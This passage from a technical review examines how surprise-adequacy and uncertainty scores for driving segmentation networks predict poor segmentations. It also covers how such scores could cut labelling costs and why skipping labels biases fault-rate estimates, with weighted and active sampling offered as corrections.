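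### Comparing aggregation rules

The broadest test of these rules uses a different kind of pixel score. In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty mainly with Monte Carlo dropout, which Grewal and colleagues also tested on Dave-2. Guarino and colleagues compared ways of turning pixel values into an image score on ten datasets, including tissue samples, lung scans, crops and street scenes. They tested how well each rule separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones and identified images with poor segmentations. They found similar trends with three other uncertainty measures, but none of the four compares activation traces with a reference set.

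The plain mean over all pixels was among the weakest rules for both jobs. In six of the ten cases, it separated familiar from unfamiliar images little better than guessing. It did better on the street scenes, where the networks were trained on video game footage and the unfamiliar images came from real cities. That change affects large parts of the picture and so raises the mean. This result may not carry over to a Hyundai tester, who compares road footage with other road footage, where the differences may be smaller and more local.

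The rule closest to Hyundai's takes the mean within each predicted class and then gives every class equal weight. It was among the best at recognising unfamiliar images and did well at finding poor segmentations. Weighting the classes by area worked as well for recognising unfamiliar images but poorly for finding poor segmentations, because many errors occurred in small objects. These results support Hyundai's decision to keep classes separate. They don't support its use of a mean within each class, because Guarino and colleagues' class-based rules all use one too. Those rules also leave out the background class, so an object that the network labels as background adds nothing to the score.

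The best rule for finding poor segmentations averages uncertainty over only the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the predicted objects cover. If the objects cover 10% of the image, the rule averages over the most uncertain 10% of all pixels. Those pixels can come from anywhere in the image, so a missed object can still contribute to the score.

Averaging only the pixels above a fixed threshold can lower an image's score when the image becomes more surprising. With a threshold of 10, image A in the earlier example scores 30, the average of its 20 unusual pixels. If another 100 pixels rise from 5 to 11, they also pass the threshold and the average falls to 14.2. In Guarino and colleagues' tests, this rule performed worst at recognising unfamiliar images, though it found poor segmentations well on some datasets.

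No single rule performed best in every case, so the paper also combines several. Each image gets a list of scores, one from each rule. The combined score is essentially LSA, with this list in place of the activation trace and familiar images as the reference set. It performed well in both tests but needs a large, representative set of familiar images.

*U-SEG* (2026), another comparison of segmentation uncertainty methods, however, tentatively favours the simple rule of aggregating over the whole image. A tester would therefore benefit from comparing several rules on a few hundred labelled images from the intended application before relying on one.

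### Using the position of the scores

None of the rules in the table uses pixel positions. Twenty surprising pixels scattered along the edge of the road give the same result as twenty in one clump, although the clump is more likely to be an object. One of the rules that Guarino and colleagues tested slides a small window across the image and keeps the highest average. This rule beat the plain mean on microscope images in which the uncertainty formed clusters, but often gave similar results elsewhere.

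Hyundai's random sample suits such a rule poorly because it leaves gaps between the scored pixels. The tester could avoid this by scoring the original grid, where the network already computes class probabilities for each cell. At the reported MDSA speed, scoring all 2,688 cells would take 0.05 seconds, less than scoring the 5,000 sampled pixels. The missed 1,200-pixel vehicle covers about 19 cells. A three-by-three-cell window inside it would average 30, while no window in the uniform image B would average more than 6. Kim and colleagues did not try this, and it would still fail when the vehicle's features look like road.

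Scoring whole segments, meaning connected areas of one predicted class, would also keep small objects from being averaged out. *Uncertainty and Prediction Quality Estimation for Semantic Segmentation via Graph Neural Networks* (2024) estimates the IoU of each predicted segment from features such as its uncertainty and position. A tester could then send an image for labelling because one car has a low estimated IoU, even if the other cars are fine. But a vehicle that the network labels as road has no segment of its own, so it gets no score. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) partly addresses this problem by training the segmentation network to be more sensitive to unfamiliar objects. This produces many false alarms, which a second, smaller model is meant to remove.

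A car on the road may not need to combine the pixel scores at all. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class to reject individual pixels. They tested three networks on four driving datasets and found that rejecting the most distant pixels could greatly reduce the risk of misclassification, but left more of the image unclassified. This is good evidence that the pixel scores are informative, though someone buying labels for whole images still has to combine them.

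### Object-level scores

Object detectors draw a box around each object instead of labelling every pixel, so the tester gets one score per object and the averaging problem is smaller. But the missed-object problem gets worse, because a detector that misses a vehicle draws no box and the tester has nothing to score. When a segmentation model misses a vehicle, the vehicle's pixels are still scored as road.

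*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) measured how often this happens with kinds of objects the detector never learned. It tested several ways of scoring predicted objects, including the Mahalanobis distance on each object's features. An earlier benchmark had evaluated such scores only on the boxes that the detector drew. One detector trained on driving images drew no boxes on 59% of the images in one test set, so the benchmark's results covered only the other 41%.

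Montoya and colleagues then counted the unknown objects themselves. When these resembled the training classes, as a fox resembles a dog, the methods correctly identified about 14% of them on average. For the least similar objects, scores based on internal features identified about 9%, and scores based on the detector's outputs identified 3%. Most unknown objects therefore went unnoticed. A detector learns to ignore objects outside its classes, so it might miss familiar vehicles less often than these figures suggest. Lowering the confidence needed to draw a box would give the tester more objects to score, but also more false detections.

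When an image contains several objects, the tester still has to combine their scores. In *Extending Dataset Pruning to Object Detection*, Yagi (2025) compared the mean, the sum and the maximum when choosing which labelled images to keep for training. One score, based on how much the detector's confidence varied during training, did poorly with the mean and much better with the sum or the maximum. Another, based on how much the overlap between predicted and true boxes varied, worked with all three, though the maximum was best when few images were kept. For test selection, the sum would favour crowded scenes, which also cost more to label when a labelling service charges by the segment. Yagi's method includes every real object, even those the detector missed, because it starts from the true boxes, which a tester with unlabelled images doesn't have.

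*Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) offers a partial substitute. It alters an image several times, for example by simulating different weather, runs the detector on each copy and measures how well the boxes overlap. The alterations don't move anything in the image, so a reliable detector should draw its boxes in the same places. A vehicle that the detector misses in the original but finds in some of the copies would lower the agreement and flag the image, but one that it misses in every copy would leave the score unchanged.

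## Segmentation: does surprise predict poor results?

Ranking images by surprise helps a tester only if the surprising ones tend to have low IoU. Kim and colleagues checked this on the first Hyundai test set, whose 2,186 images already had human labels. For each image, they calculated one IoU per class or class group, from all the pixels of that class in the image, and compared it with the image's surprise score.

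### Surprise and IoU

The table gives the Spearman correlations between surprise and IoU. The closer a value is to −1, the more consistently more surprising images have lower IoU.

| Class or class group | Test images | LSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.715 | −0.718 |
| Road markers | 1,022 | −0.592 | −0.608 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.639 | −0.556 |
| Lanes | 2,169 | −0.500 | −0.456 |
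| Void | 1,058 | −0.214 | −0.224 |

If surprise and IoU have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, the correlation of −0.556 for vehicles means that, of two random images containing vehicles, the more surprising one has the lower IoU about 70% of the time. The figure is about 76% for road and about 58% for void, compared with 50% by chance.

Kim and colleagues expected surprise to work poorly for the void class because the annotators of this dataset labelled everything outside the road as void. The void traces therefore have no consistent features, which makes it hard to define an unusual void pixel. The second Hyundai dataset has a separate class for structures beside the road, which might help. Kim and colleagues write that surprise also worked as expected on that dataset, but they report no correlations for it.

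MDSA does about as well as LSA on road and road markers but worse on vehicles. The two rankings are nearly identical, but they differ enough to allow a gap of this size. In the two-image example, LSA would be right about 73% of the time and MDSA about 70%, a small loss in accuracy that MDSA's speed justifies.

The p-values greatly overstate the evidence because they are calculated as if every image were independent. The images are video frames, so many may be near-duplicates, as in the Udacity test set. Even the weak void correlation has a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, but if the void images contained only as much information as 50 independent scenes, that p-value would be about 0.12, which is not significant. The p-value for vehicles would still be about 0.00003. So the stronger correlations are probably real, but nobody can say how precise they are without knowing how many separate drives the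 videos cover.

Kim and colleagues also looked at the images with the highest and lowest 5% of scores. The surprising ones showed shadows with complex patterns, several vehicles at once, or strong headlights at night, and the high pixel scores tended to fall on those features. The unsurprising ones mostly showed bare road. These patterns are useful for planning the next round of data collection, but they also suggest that part of the correlation may come from the difference between day and night, which a tester could identify from the recording time alone. If night frames are both more surprising and harder to segment, surprise will correlate with IoU across the whole test set, even if it doesn't separate well-segmented night frames from poorly segmented ones.

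Object size may also explain part of the correlation between surprise and IoU. Suppose the network draws a vehicle one pixel too large on every side. The IoU is 100/144, or 0.69, for a vehicle of 10 by 10 pixels, but 0.96 for one of 100 by 100 pixels. Small vehicles also have a larger share of their pixels near a border, where the blended traces may look unusual. Small size could therefore raise surprise and lower IoU at the same time. In *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018) tested how well size alone predicts the IoU of connected segments in street scenes. They measured size as the ratio of a segment's area to the number of pixels on its boundary, and its correlation with IoU was 0.51 for one network and 0.71 for another. Kim and colleagues did not check how much of their correlation remains among vehicles of similar size.

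The vehicle correlation probably leaves out the images in which the network missed every vehicle, since they have no vehicle score. Kim and colleagues don't say how many such images there are. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which tests similar scores on medical scans, is more open about this and reports entirely missed structures separately, as undetectable failures.

A correlation also doesn't distinguish between labelling a surprising image that the network segments well, which wastes one label, and skipping an unsurprising image that it segments badly, which leaves a fault undetected. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) makes this point about uncertainty in laser-scanner data, where a single rank correlation cannot separate a model that is wrong and certain from one that is wrong and uncertain.

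### Retraining on surprising images

Kim and colleagues then tested whether surprising images also make better training data. They had 70,532 labelled images from a later collection campaign. They kept 10,000 for testing and randomly chose another 16,750 as a base training set. From the rest, they took the 24,898 images with more than 1,000 vehicle pixels and ranked them by surprise. They added 1,675, 3,375 or 5,025 of these to the base set, choosing them from the most surprising 30%, from the least surprising 30% or at random. They trained one network on each of the nine enlarged sets and one on the base set alone.

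The base network had an IoU of 0.3831 for vehicle bodies. The table shows the IoU after each addition.

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | **0.4329** | 0.4305 | 0.4246 |
| 3,375 | 0.4253 | **0.4397** | 0.4269 |
| 5,025 | 0.4392 | 0.4359 | **0.4417** |

Every addition of images raised the IoU, by 0.050 on average. The level of surprise made far less difference. Averaged over the three sizes, the IoU was 0.432 for high surprise, 0.435 for low surprise and 0.431 for random images. None of the runs added images without vehicles, so the experiment can't show whether the networks improved because they had more vehicles to learn from or just more images.

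Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprising images help more when only a few can be added, and that variety among the new images matters more as their number grows. That is plausible, but it depends on high-surprise images having done best at the smallest size. If surprise made no difference, high-surprise images would still do best in at least one of the three sizes about 70% of the time.

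The margin was also tiny. With 1,675 images, high surprise beat low surprise by an IoU of 0.0024. When Kim and colleagues doubled the number of high-surprise images, the IoU fell by 0.0076, about three times that margin. More images of the same kind are unlikely to make a network worse, so most of that fall is probably random variation between training runs. The results for vehicle wheels have the same three winners, but they come from the same networks, so they don't count as a second experiment.

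The simplest interpretation is that surprise level made no measurable difference, but one run per condition could easily miss a small effect. If the IoU varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, it would take about 16 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.005. The paper's conclusion that surprise can effectively guide the choice of images for retraining is stronger than these results support. Retraining Dave-2 on altered images was similarly inconclusive.

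Choosing difficult images worked better in a study that used a different score and far less data. In *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs*, Oguz, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 21 ultrasound images to find the placenta, then added images from a pool of 40, five at a time. With 5 to 25 images added, choosing those with the lowest confidence gave significantly better results than choosing at random. With 30 added, three quarters of the pool, random selection did better. They trained three networks for each condition.

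This fits Kim and colleagues' idea that selection matters most when additions are few, but the datasets differ greatly in size. Five images enlarge a training set of 21 by almost a quarter, while Hyundai's smallest addition enlarged a set of 16,750 by a tenth. The ultrasound network had been trained on very few examples, so a well-chosen image could improve it much more.

### Simpler predictors of segmentation quality

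Kim and colleagues compared LSA with MDSA but not with any other kind of score. The obvious alternative is the uncertainty in the network's own class probabilities, which a tester could average over the predicted vehicles without a reference set or stored traces.

Rottmann and colleagues' method, known as MetaSeg, uses two such measures. For a pixel with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_q$ over $q$ classes, they are

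$$E=-\frac{1}{\log q}\sum_{c=1}^{q}p_c\log p_c,\qquad D=1-p_{\text{first}}+p_{\text{second}}$$

where $p_{\text{first}}$ and $p_{\text{second}}$ are the two largest probabilities. Both the entropy $E$ and the margin score $D$ run from 0, when the network puts all its probability on one class, to 1, when it spreads it equally. They differ when the network hesitates between just two classes. With 12 classes, as in the first Hyundai dataset, a pixel with probability 0.5 for road and 0.5 for vehicle has an entropy of only 0.28, because the network has ruled out the other ten. Its margin score is 1, the maximum.

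Rottmann and colleagues averaged these scores over each predicted segment in 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, a public driving dataset, using one accurate and one weaker network. Mean entropy correlated with IoU at −0.70 for both networks, and the mean margin score correlated at −0.85. The margin score may predict IoU better because many segmentation mistakes come from confusing two classes.

These correlations look stronger than Hyundai's −0.556 for vehicles, but the two studies measured different things. Rottmann and colleagues scored single segments and used the ordinary Pearson correlation. They also adjusted IoU slightly so that a segment isn't penalised when other segments correctly cover the rest of the object. About a quarter of the accurate network's segments overlapped no real object of their class, and such clear failures may be easier to recognise than differences in quality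 between whole images. The comparison doesn't prove that the margin score would beat surprise on Hyundai's data, but it suggests that the margin score is a strong baseline for surprise.

Combining the measures works better still. A linear regression on entropy alone explained 49% of the variation in IoU. When Rottmann and colleagues added the margin score, size, predicted class and other features, the regression explained 75% for the accurate network and 81% for the weaker one. Fitting it requires some labelled images, which the single scores don't need. When they used the combined features to classify segments as real or false, they still missed 4,480 of the accurate network's 11,331 false segments.

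Scores based on activation traces have a clearer advantage at finding unfamiliar objects. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) tested a network trained on Cityscapes on street scenes with objects it had never learned, such as cats and sofas. One of the paper's scores estimates density from the 20 nearest training traces, so it is closely related to LSA. The paper compared this score with entropy for finding the pixels of unfamiliar objects and, separately, for finding pixels that the network misclassified in a mixture of foggy and other varied scenes.

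The table gives average precision in percent, which is the share of flagged pixels that were flagged correctly, averaged over different thresholds. Values cannot be compared across columns, because a random score has a higher average precision when there are more pixels to find.

| Score | Pasted objects | Real obstacles | Misclassified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 | 0.3 | 38.9 |
| Entropy | 15.4 | 2.9 | 68.4 |
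| Trace density | 44.0 | 3.5 | 68.0 |

Trace density found pasted objects far better than entropy did, but it had almost no advantage on real obstacles, most of which were very small. It was also sensitive to how the objects looked. On another set of pasted objects, its average precision fell from 50.4% to 36.5% after Blum and colleagues updated the set with new objects and blended them more realistically into the scenes. Entropy's average precision stayed at about 24%.

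The two scores detected misclassified pixels equally well. Detecting such pixels matters more to a tester, who wants to find the network's mistakes whether or not something unfamiliar caused them. Many mistakes occur on familiar things, such as the edge of a car or a worn lane marking, where the network's probabilities already indicate uncertainty. A version of trace density that took the predicted class into account reached only 58.0%. This result isn't necessarily evidence against Hyundai's class-by-class scores, because Blum and colleagues linked each training trace to every class in its patch of the image, while Kim and colleagues enlarged the traces so that each had one label.

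*U-SEG* found a similar difference between recognising unfamiliar images and finding poor segmentations. Mutual information, which measures how much several versions of a prediction disagree, was clearly the best measure for the first task. No measure was clearly best for the second, but forms of entropy were at or near the top.

Other recent work predicts the quality of a whole segmentation. Oguz and colleagues run the network on flipped or noisy copies of a medical scan and measure how much the predictions differ at each point. They then remove uncertain points from the segmented region in steps and track how quickly it shrinks. If most of the region remains, confidence is high. They compare this confidence with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their volumes. Dice and IoU rank segmentations of one structure in the same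 order.

For the front part of the hippocampus, a brain structure, the correlation ranged from 0.757 to 0.785 across four repetitions with different training data. For an older score, based on how much the predicted volume varies, it ranged from 0.247 to 0.668 in magnitude. Oguz and colleagues also found that poor segmentations rarely received high confidence, which a correlation alone doesn't establish. The method needs several runs per image. A scan with one known structure is also simpler than a street with an unknown number of vehicles.

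A team can also train a second model to predict quality directly. Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), in *MetaErr*, train one on held-out labelled images to predict whether the original network will be right, and suggest using IoU as the target for segmentation. They tested the idea only on image classifiers, and some of their figures cannot be correct. Their network classifies 64.08% of a set of small photographs correctly, so even a perfect ranking could reach only 91.5% accuracy on the 70% of images ranked highest, but they report 92.54% for one method. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data*, instead estimate measures such as the Dice score on new, unlabelled scans without changing how the original model is trained.

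Surprise could still be worth computing if it added information to these signals. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested this on an image classifier and found that a feature distance did not improve error detection beyond the network's own confidence. The distance and the confidence were far from identical, with a rank correlation of only about 0.39, but the part of the distance that confidence did not explain may have been mostly noise. The distance was simpler than MDSA because it ignored how features vary together, and the paper does not claim that its result holds for stronger distances.

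MetaSeg provides a direct way to run the same test on segmentation because its regression accepts any map of pixel scores. A tester could add MDSA to the entropy, margin and size features and check whether the predicted IoU becomes more accurate on drives not used to fit the regression.

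## Labelling savings: what was saved and at what error

If surprising images tend to have low IoU, a team might label only the surprising ones and assume the network segments the rest well. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Hyundai data and concluded that a team can save 30 to 50% of its manual labelling cost with a negligible effect on the evaluation. This saving applies to labels for test images, and it depends heavily on what counts as a mistake.

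### Skipping the least surprising images

The first Hyundai test set already had human labels, so Kim and colleagues could use it to simulate labelling fewer images. They ranked the images by MDSA, skipped a chosen percentage from the bottom of the ranking and treated the network's segmentation of each skipped image as correct, with an IoU of 1. They then used the human labels to measure the error this introduced.

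They measured the error in two ways. For one class, a set $S$ of skipped images and an IoU threshold $t$,

$$\text{classification inaccuracy}=\frac{\big|\{i\in S:\mathrm{IoU}_i<t\}\big|}{|S|},\qquad \text{IoU inaccuracy}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big(1-\mathrm{IoU}_i\big)$$

Classification inaccuracy is the share of skipped images in which the network segmented that class badly. IoU inaccuracy is the average amount by which the assumed IoU of 1 was too high.

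With the threshold at 0.5, classification inaccuracy stayed below 5% for vehicles, lanes and road markers when up to half the images were skipped, and reached 5% for road markers when 55% were skipped. The test set has 972 images with vehicles, so at most 24 of the 486 skipped ones were bad. IoU inaccuracy for vehicles was 0.1 with 40% skipped, so the skipped images had an average IoU of about 0.9.

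The results get worse at stricter thresholds. Kim and colleagues plot them without giving percentages, but the vertical scales indicate how much worse they get. The scale runs to 0.2 for a threshold of 0.5, 0.3 for 0.6, 0.8 for 0.7, and 1 for 0.8 and 0.9. So at thresholds of 0.7 and above, most of the skipped images were bad for at least one class at some level of skipping. That class may be void, which surprise predicts poorly.

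A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. A predicted region the same size as the vehicle can pass with a third of its area outside the vehicle. Pooling all the vehicles in an image can also hide a vehicle that the network missed completely. If the network segments a lorry of 10,000 pixels perfectly but misses a motorcycle of 1,000 pixels, the IoU is 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, which passes even the strictest threshold in the study. The vehicle results, like the correlations, probably leave out the images in which the network missed every vehicle.

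Each saving also applies to only one class or class group, because each has its own surprise ranking. An image with ordinary lanes and an unusual vehicle would be skipped in the lane ranking and labelled in the vehicle ranking. Suppose the tester skips an image only if it is in the lower half of all three rankings, for vehicles, lanes and road markers. If the rankings were unrelated, this would save one image in eight. They are probably related, since darkness or glare affects everything in the picture, so the saving would be between 12.5% and 50%. A tester who pays by the segment could recover some of the lost saving by labelling only the surprising classes in each image.

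### From skipped images to the final result

The tester wants one figure for the whole test set, and the error in that figure is the share of images skipped multiplied by the inaccuracy among them. For vehicles, skipping 40% with an IoU inaccuracy of 0.1 raises the average IoU by 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04. Skipping half the images with a classification inaccuracy of 5% lowers the reported fault rate by 2.5 percentage points.

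Whether an error of 0.04 is negligible depends on the decision that follows. In the Hyundai retraining experiment, adding training images raised the vehicle IoU by 0.050 on average, so an error of 0.04 could hide most of such a gain. If the tester evaluated the original and retrained networks in the same way, the errors would partly cancel, but not completely, because each network has its own surprise ranking and makes its own mistakes.

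The error would probably have been larger on the second Hyundai dataset, where the base network's IoU for vehicle bodies was only 0.38, but Kim and colleagues did not repeat the simulation there. If 0.38 is an average over images that contain vehicles, and the least surprising 40% again had an IoU of 0.9, the other 60% would need to average about 0.03. That is implausible, so the IoU on the skipped images would have to be well below 0.9. Accepting a network's predictions is safest when the network is already good, but the tester may not know whether it is before the evaluation.

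### What random labels would give

The simulation has no random baseline; Kim and colleagues used random selection only in the retraining experiment. If a tester skipped images at random, the share of bad images among those skipped would, on average, equal the class's overall fault rate, however many were skipped. An inaccuracy of 5% for road markers would therefore be a strong result if 20% of all the images were bad, but a weak one if 6% were. Given the correlations between surprise and IoU, skipping by surprise very likely does better than skipping at random, but Kim and colleagues don't report by how much.

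A tester can make better use of random labels by labelling a random half of the images. That half is representative, so the tester doesn't need to assume anything about the other half.

In an invented example, a test set has 10,000 images, and 5% of the less surprising half and 20% of the more surprising half are faulty. The set contains 250 + 1,000 = 1,250 faulty images, so the true fault rate is 12.5%. A tester who labels the surprising half and accepts the rest finds 1,000 faults and reports 10%. A tester who labels a random half reports 12.5% on average, with a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points, so the estimate is almost always within one percentage point of the true rate.

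A random sample of only 175 images would typically be wrong by 2.5 points. In this example, labelling 5,000 images chosen by surprise and accepting all other predictions as correct measures the fault rate about as well as labelling 175 random images. Accepting unchecked predictions can also only make the network look better than it is, whereas a random sample can err in either direction.

The surprising half contains more faults for the engineers to study, 1,000 compared with 625 in the random half. Choosing by surprise is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but the same labels give a misleading estimate of how often the network makes them.

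### Sampling and weighting

A tester can both find faults and estimate the overall fault rate by labelling mostly surprising images, adding a random sample of unsurprising ones and weighting the results. Suppose the tester labels 4,500 random images from the surprising half of the test set and 500 from the unsurprising half. On average, 900 of the surprising images and 25 of the unsurprising ones are faulty, which gives rates of 20% and 5%. The two halves have equal weight, so the estimated overall fault rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%.

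The table compares five ways to spend 5,000 labels in this example. For the random and weighted samples, the error is one standard error.

| Images labelled | Reported fault rate | Error in points | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising half, rest accepted | 10% | 2.5 too low | 1,000 |
| Surprising half, rest ignored | 20% | 7.5 too high | 1,000 |
| Random half | 12.5% on average | 0.33 either way | 625 |
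| 4,500 surprising, 500 unsurprising, weighted | 12.5% on average | 0.47 either way | 925 |
| 3,240 surprising, 1,760 unsurprising, weighted | 12.5% on average | 0.30 either way | 736 |

The last row is close to the most precise split possible, but is only slightly more precise than a random half. The split with 500 unsurprising images is less precise but finds 300 more faults than the random half. For most teams, the extra faults found would be worth the lost precision.

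The tester can also give each image its own chance of selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, describe a method that draws images one at a time, with higher probability for those likely to contribute most to the error, and then corrects for the uneven selection. With $N$ images in the pool and $M$ labels, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_m,\qquad v_m=(1-c_m)+\frac{c_m}{r_m\,q_m},\qquad c_m=\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

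Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th image drawn, for example 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, and $q_m$ is the probability of drawing that image from the $r_m=N-m+1$ images still unlabelled. If every remaining image is equally likely to be drawn, $q_m$ equals $1/r_m$, all the weights are 1, and the formula becomes an ordinary average. With 100 labels from a pool of 10,000, the first image drawn gets a weight of about 0.5 if it was twice as likely as average to be drawn, and about 2 if half as likely.

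The correction works only if every image has some chance of selection. Hyundai's fixed cut-off gives the skipped images a probability of zero, so no weight can make up for their absence. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability for every image, which also keeps the weights from becoming very large. Without the weights, their estimates clearly overstated the network's error, as in the second row of the table.

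In tests on image classifiers, the method matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter as many labels on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. These savings are at least as large as Hyundai's and come without the bias, but they are measured against random sampling, while Hyundai's are measured against labelling everything. A later paper, *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), extends the approach to language models.

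The gains depended on how the selection probabilities were calculated. In theory, it is best to draw each image with probability proportional to its expected loss. Kossen and colleagues estimate that loss with a separate model, often an ensemble, because a network tends to be confident about some of its own worst mistakes. In one experiment with little training data, choosing images by the tested network's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling.

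A surprise score doesn't measure expected loss, so an MDSA of 20 doesn't mean twice the expected error of an MDSA of 10. A tester could label a pilot sample, work out the fault rate at each level of surprise and use those rates to set the probabilities.

### Surprise as a sampling weight

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) tested LSA and DSA in this role. It compared eight sampling schemes on nine image classifiers and two steering networks, repeating each test 30 times. In the main experiments, each scheme was limited to 200 labels.

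Most of the schemes estimated accuracy about as well as simple random sampling, but many found more failures. The table gives the average number of misclassified images among the 200. In the lower three rows, the chance of drawing an image is proportional to its score. Low confidence is one minus the highest class probability.

| Sampling | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
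| By LSA | 25.4 | 63.5 | 110.2 |
| By DSA | 24.7 | 65.7 | 97.3 |
| By low confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |

Both surprise scores beat random sampling on all three datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-10. Selecting the inputs with low confidence scores, which any classifier already provides, did far better. DeepGini also did far better in Weiss and Tonella's comparison.

Surprise may do worse here partly because of how the scheme uses the scores. It samples in proportion to them, so their size matters as well as their order. If nearly all the scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the selection is almost random even if the scores rank the failures well. DeepEST, a scheme from *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), concentrates on images whose scores exceed a threshold. With DSA on MNIST it found 73.0 failures, three times as many as proportional sampling, so the DSA scores contained much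 more information than proportional sampling used. But DeepEST's accuracy estimates were among the worst in the comparison.

The results for steering are more favourable to surprise. Guerriero and colleagues tested two versions of the Dave network on the ordinary Udacity test frames and counted frames with a steering error of at least 12.5 degrees. Random samples of 200 frames contained an average of 17.7 such errors for one network and 9.8 for the other. Sampling by LSA raised these averages to 32.7 and 31.9. Two autoencoder scores of the kind SelfOracle uses did little better than random sampling, with 18.1 and 19.1 for the first network and 12.1 and 11.4 for the second.

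The original steering papers lacked this kind of evidence. Unaltered frames with higher LSA tend to have larger steering errors, and on these frames surprise outperforms an alternative that needs no class probabilities. However, the frames come from one short, sunny drive, so the large errors may be concentrated in a few stretches of road.

Weighted estimates have a weakness of their own, which is that a single fault in an unlikely place can distort them. The simplest scheme estimates the fault rate as

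$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $N$ the number of images in the pool, $z_i$ is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of drawing that image. With 200 labels, a fault in an image of average probability adds 1/200, or half a point, to the estimate. If the image was 20 times less likely than average to be drawn, the same fault adds 10 points.

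Guerriero and colleagues saw such jumps when a scheme drew a misclassified image that had been scored as safe. The jumps were worst for a scheme that first picks a group of images with similar scores, then an image from that group. In a few cases, its estimates from 50 labels were more accurate than those from 800. Simple random sampling was the most stable of the eight schemes. Setting a minimum selection probability limits the size of the jumps. If every image is at least a fifth as likely to be drawn as average, one misclassified image can add at most 2.5 points to the estimate.

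### What the labels cost

Kim and colleagues estimated the money saved by skipping images using Google Cloud's 2020 list prices for labelling, because Hyundai's own costs are confidential. Google charged for each segment that each worker labelled, at 0.87 US dollars each for the first 50,000 in a month and 0.85 each for the next 950,000.

A Hyundai image typically contains five to ten segments. With three workers checking one another, an image needs 15 to 30 paid units and costs about 13 to 26 dollars. At 24 frames a second, one second of video needs 360 to 720 units, which gives the paper's estimate of 300 to 600 dollars.

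At the same prices, labelling all 2,186 test images would cost between 28,500 and 56,700 dollars, and labelling only half would save between 14,000 and 28,000. This assumes that all images cost the same to label. The least surprising Hyundai images mostly show bare road, so they probably contain fewer segments. If skipped images have five segments and labelled ones have ten, skipping half the images saves a third of the cost.

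The price per second of video is also based on labelling every frame. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a team that labels one frame per second cuts the bill by 96% without any surprise score. Surprise scores can then help choose among the remaining frames, but only the further savings should be attributed to them.

### Automatic labels

The 2020 prices are for colouring in segments by hand, but software now does much of the drawing. Meta's first Segment Anything model, released in 2023, outlines an object from a click or a box. The 2024 version follows the object through a video, and the 2025 version finds all the objects that match a short phrase. People still have to check and correct the outlines, and may have more to correct in fisheye footage with worn lane markings than in ordinary photographs.

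Cheaper labels make skipping them less attractive. If these tools cut the price per segment by 80%, a figure assumed here for illustration, the 14,000 to 28,000 dollars saved on the Hyundai test set would shrink to about 3,000 to 6,000, while the error from accepting unchecked predictions would stay the same.

Skipping an image amounts to labelling it automatically with the prediction of the network under test. That network is the worst possible labeller because its labels always match the predictions being tested. A separate model's labels can differ from those predictions, but the two models may make some of the same mistakes. If both miss a grey van in fog, the automatic label confirms the wrong prediction.

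*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) warns that replacing true labels with a model's predictions generally biases the estimate, and proposes a correction that combines the weights Kossen and colleagues used with model predictions for the whole test pool. A random sample gives the simplest example. Suppose 9% of 10,000 predictions are faulty according to automatic labels. People then label a random 500 of the images and find faults in 12.5%, compared with 9% under the automatic labels for the same 500. The tester adds the 3.5-point difference to the automatic figure for all 10,000 and reports 12.5%.

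If people and the automatic labeller disagree about 5% of the images, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 points for the 500 human labels alone. Reaching 1.0 point with only human labels would take roughly twice as many. A poor automatic labeller makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the labeller's mistakes are measured against the human labels.

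A team with a good automatic labeller might therefore label every image automatically and use surprise scores to decide which labels people should check, while giving the rest a minimum probability of being checked. The scores would help if the automatic labeller also tends to fail on images that are unusual for the driving network. The Hyundai study couldn't test this because it had no second labeller.

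### Test results as safety evidence

Carmakers also use test results to argue that a vehicle is safe. The main guidance on AI in this area is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), published by the international standards body ISO. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO says in the introduction that AI's uses are too varied, and the technology is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

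A team that skips labels would have to justify the omission in that argument. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the properties from which the specification derives dataset requirements, including correctness, completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability. Skipping labels puts several of these at risk. Surprising images are not representative of ordinary driving, and an unchecked prediction may not be a correct label. Weighted sampling deals with the first problem if the team records each image's probability of selection. To deal with the second, the team has to keep accepted predictions separate from human labels and not count them as passed tests.

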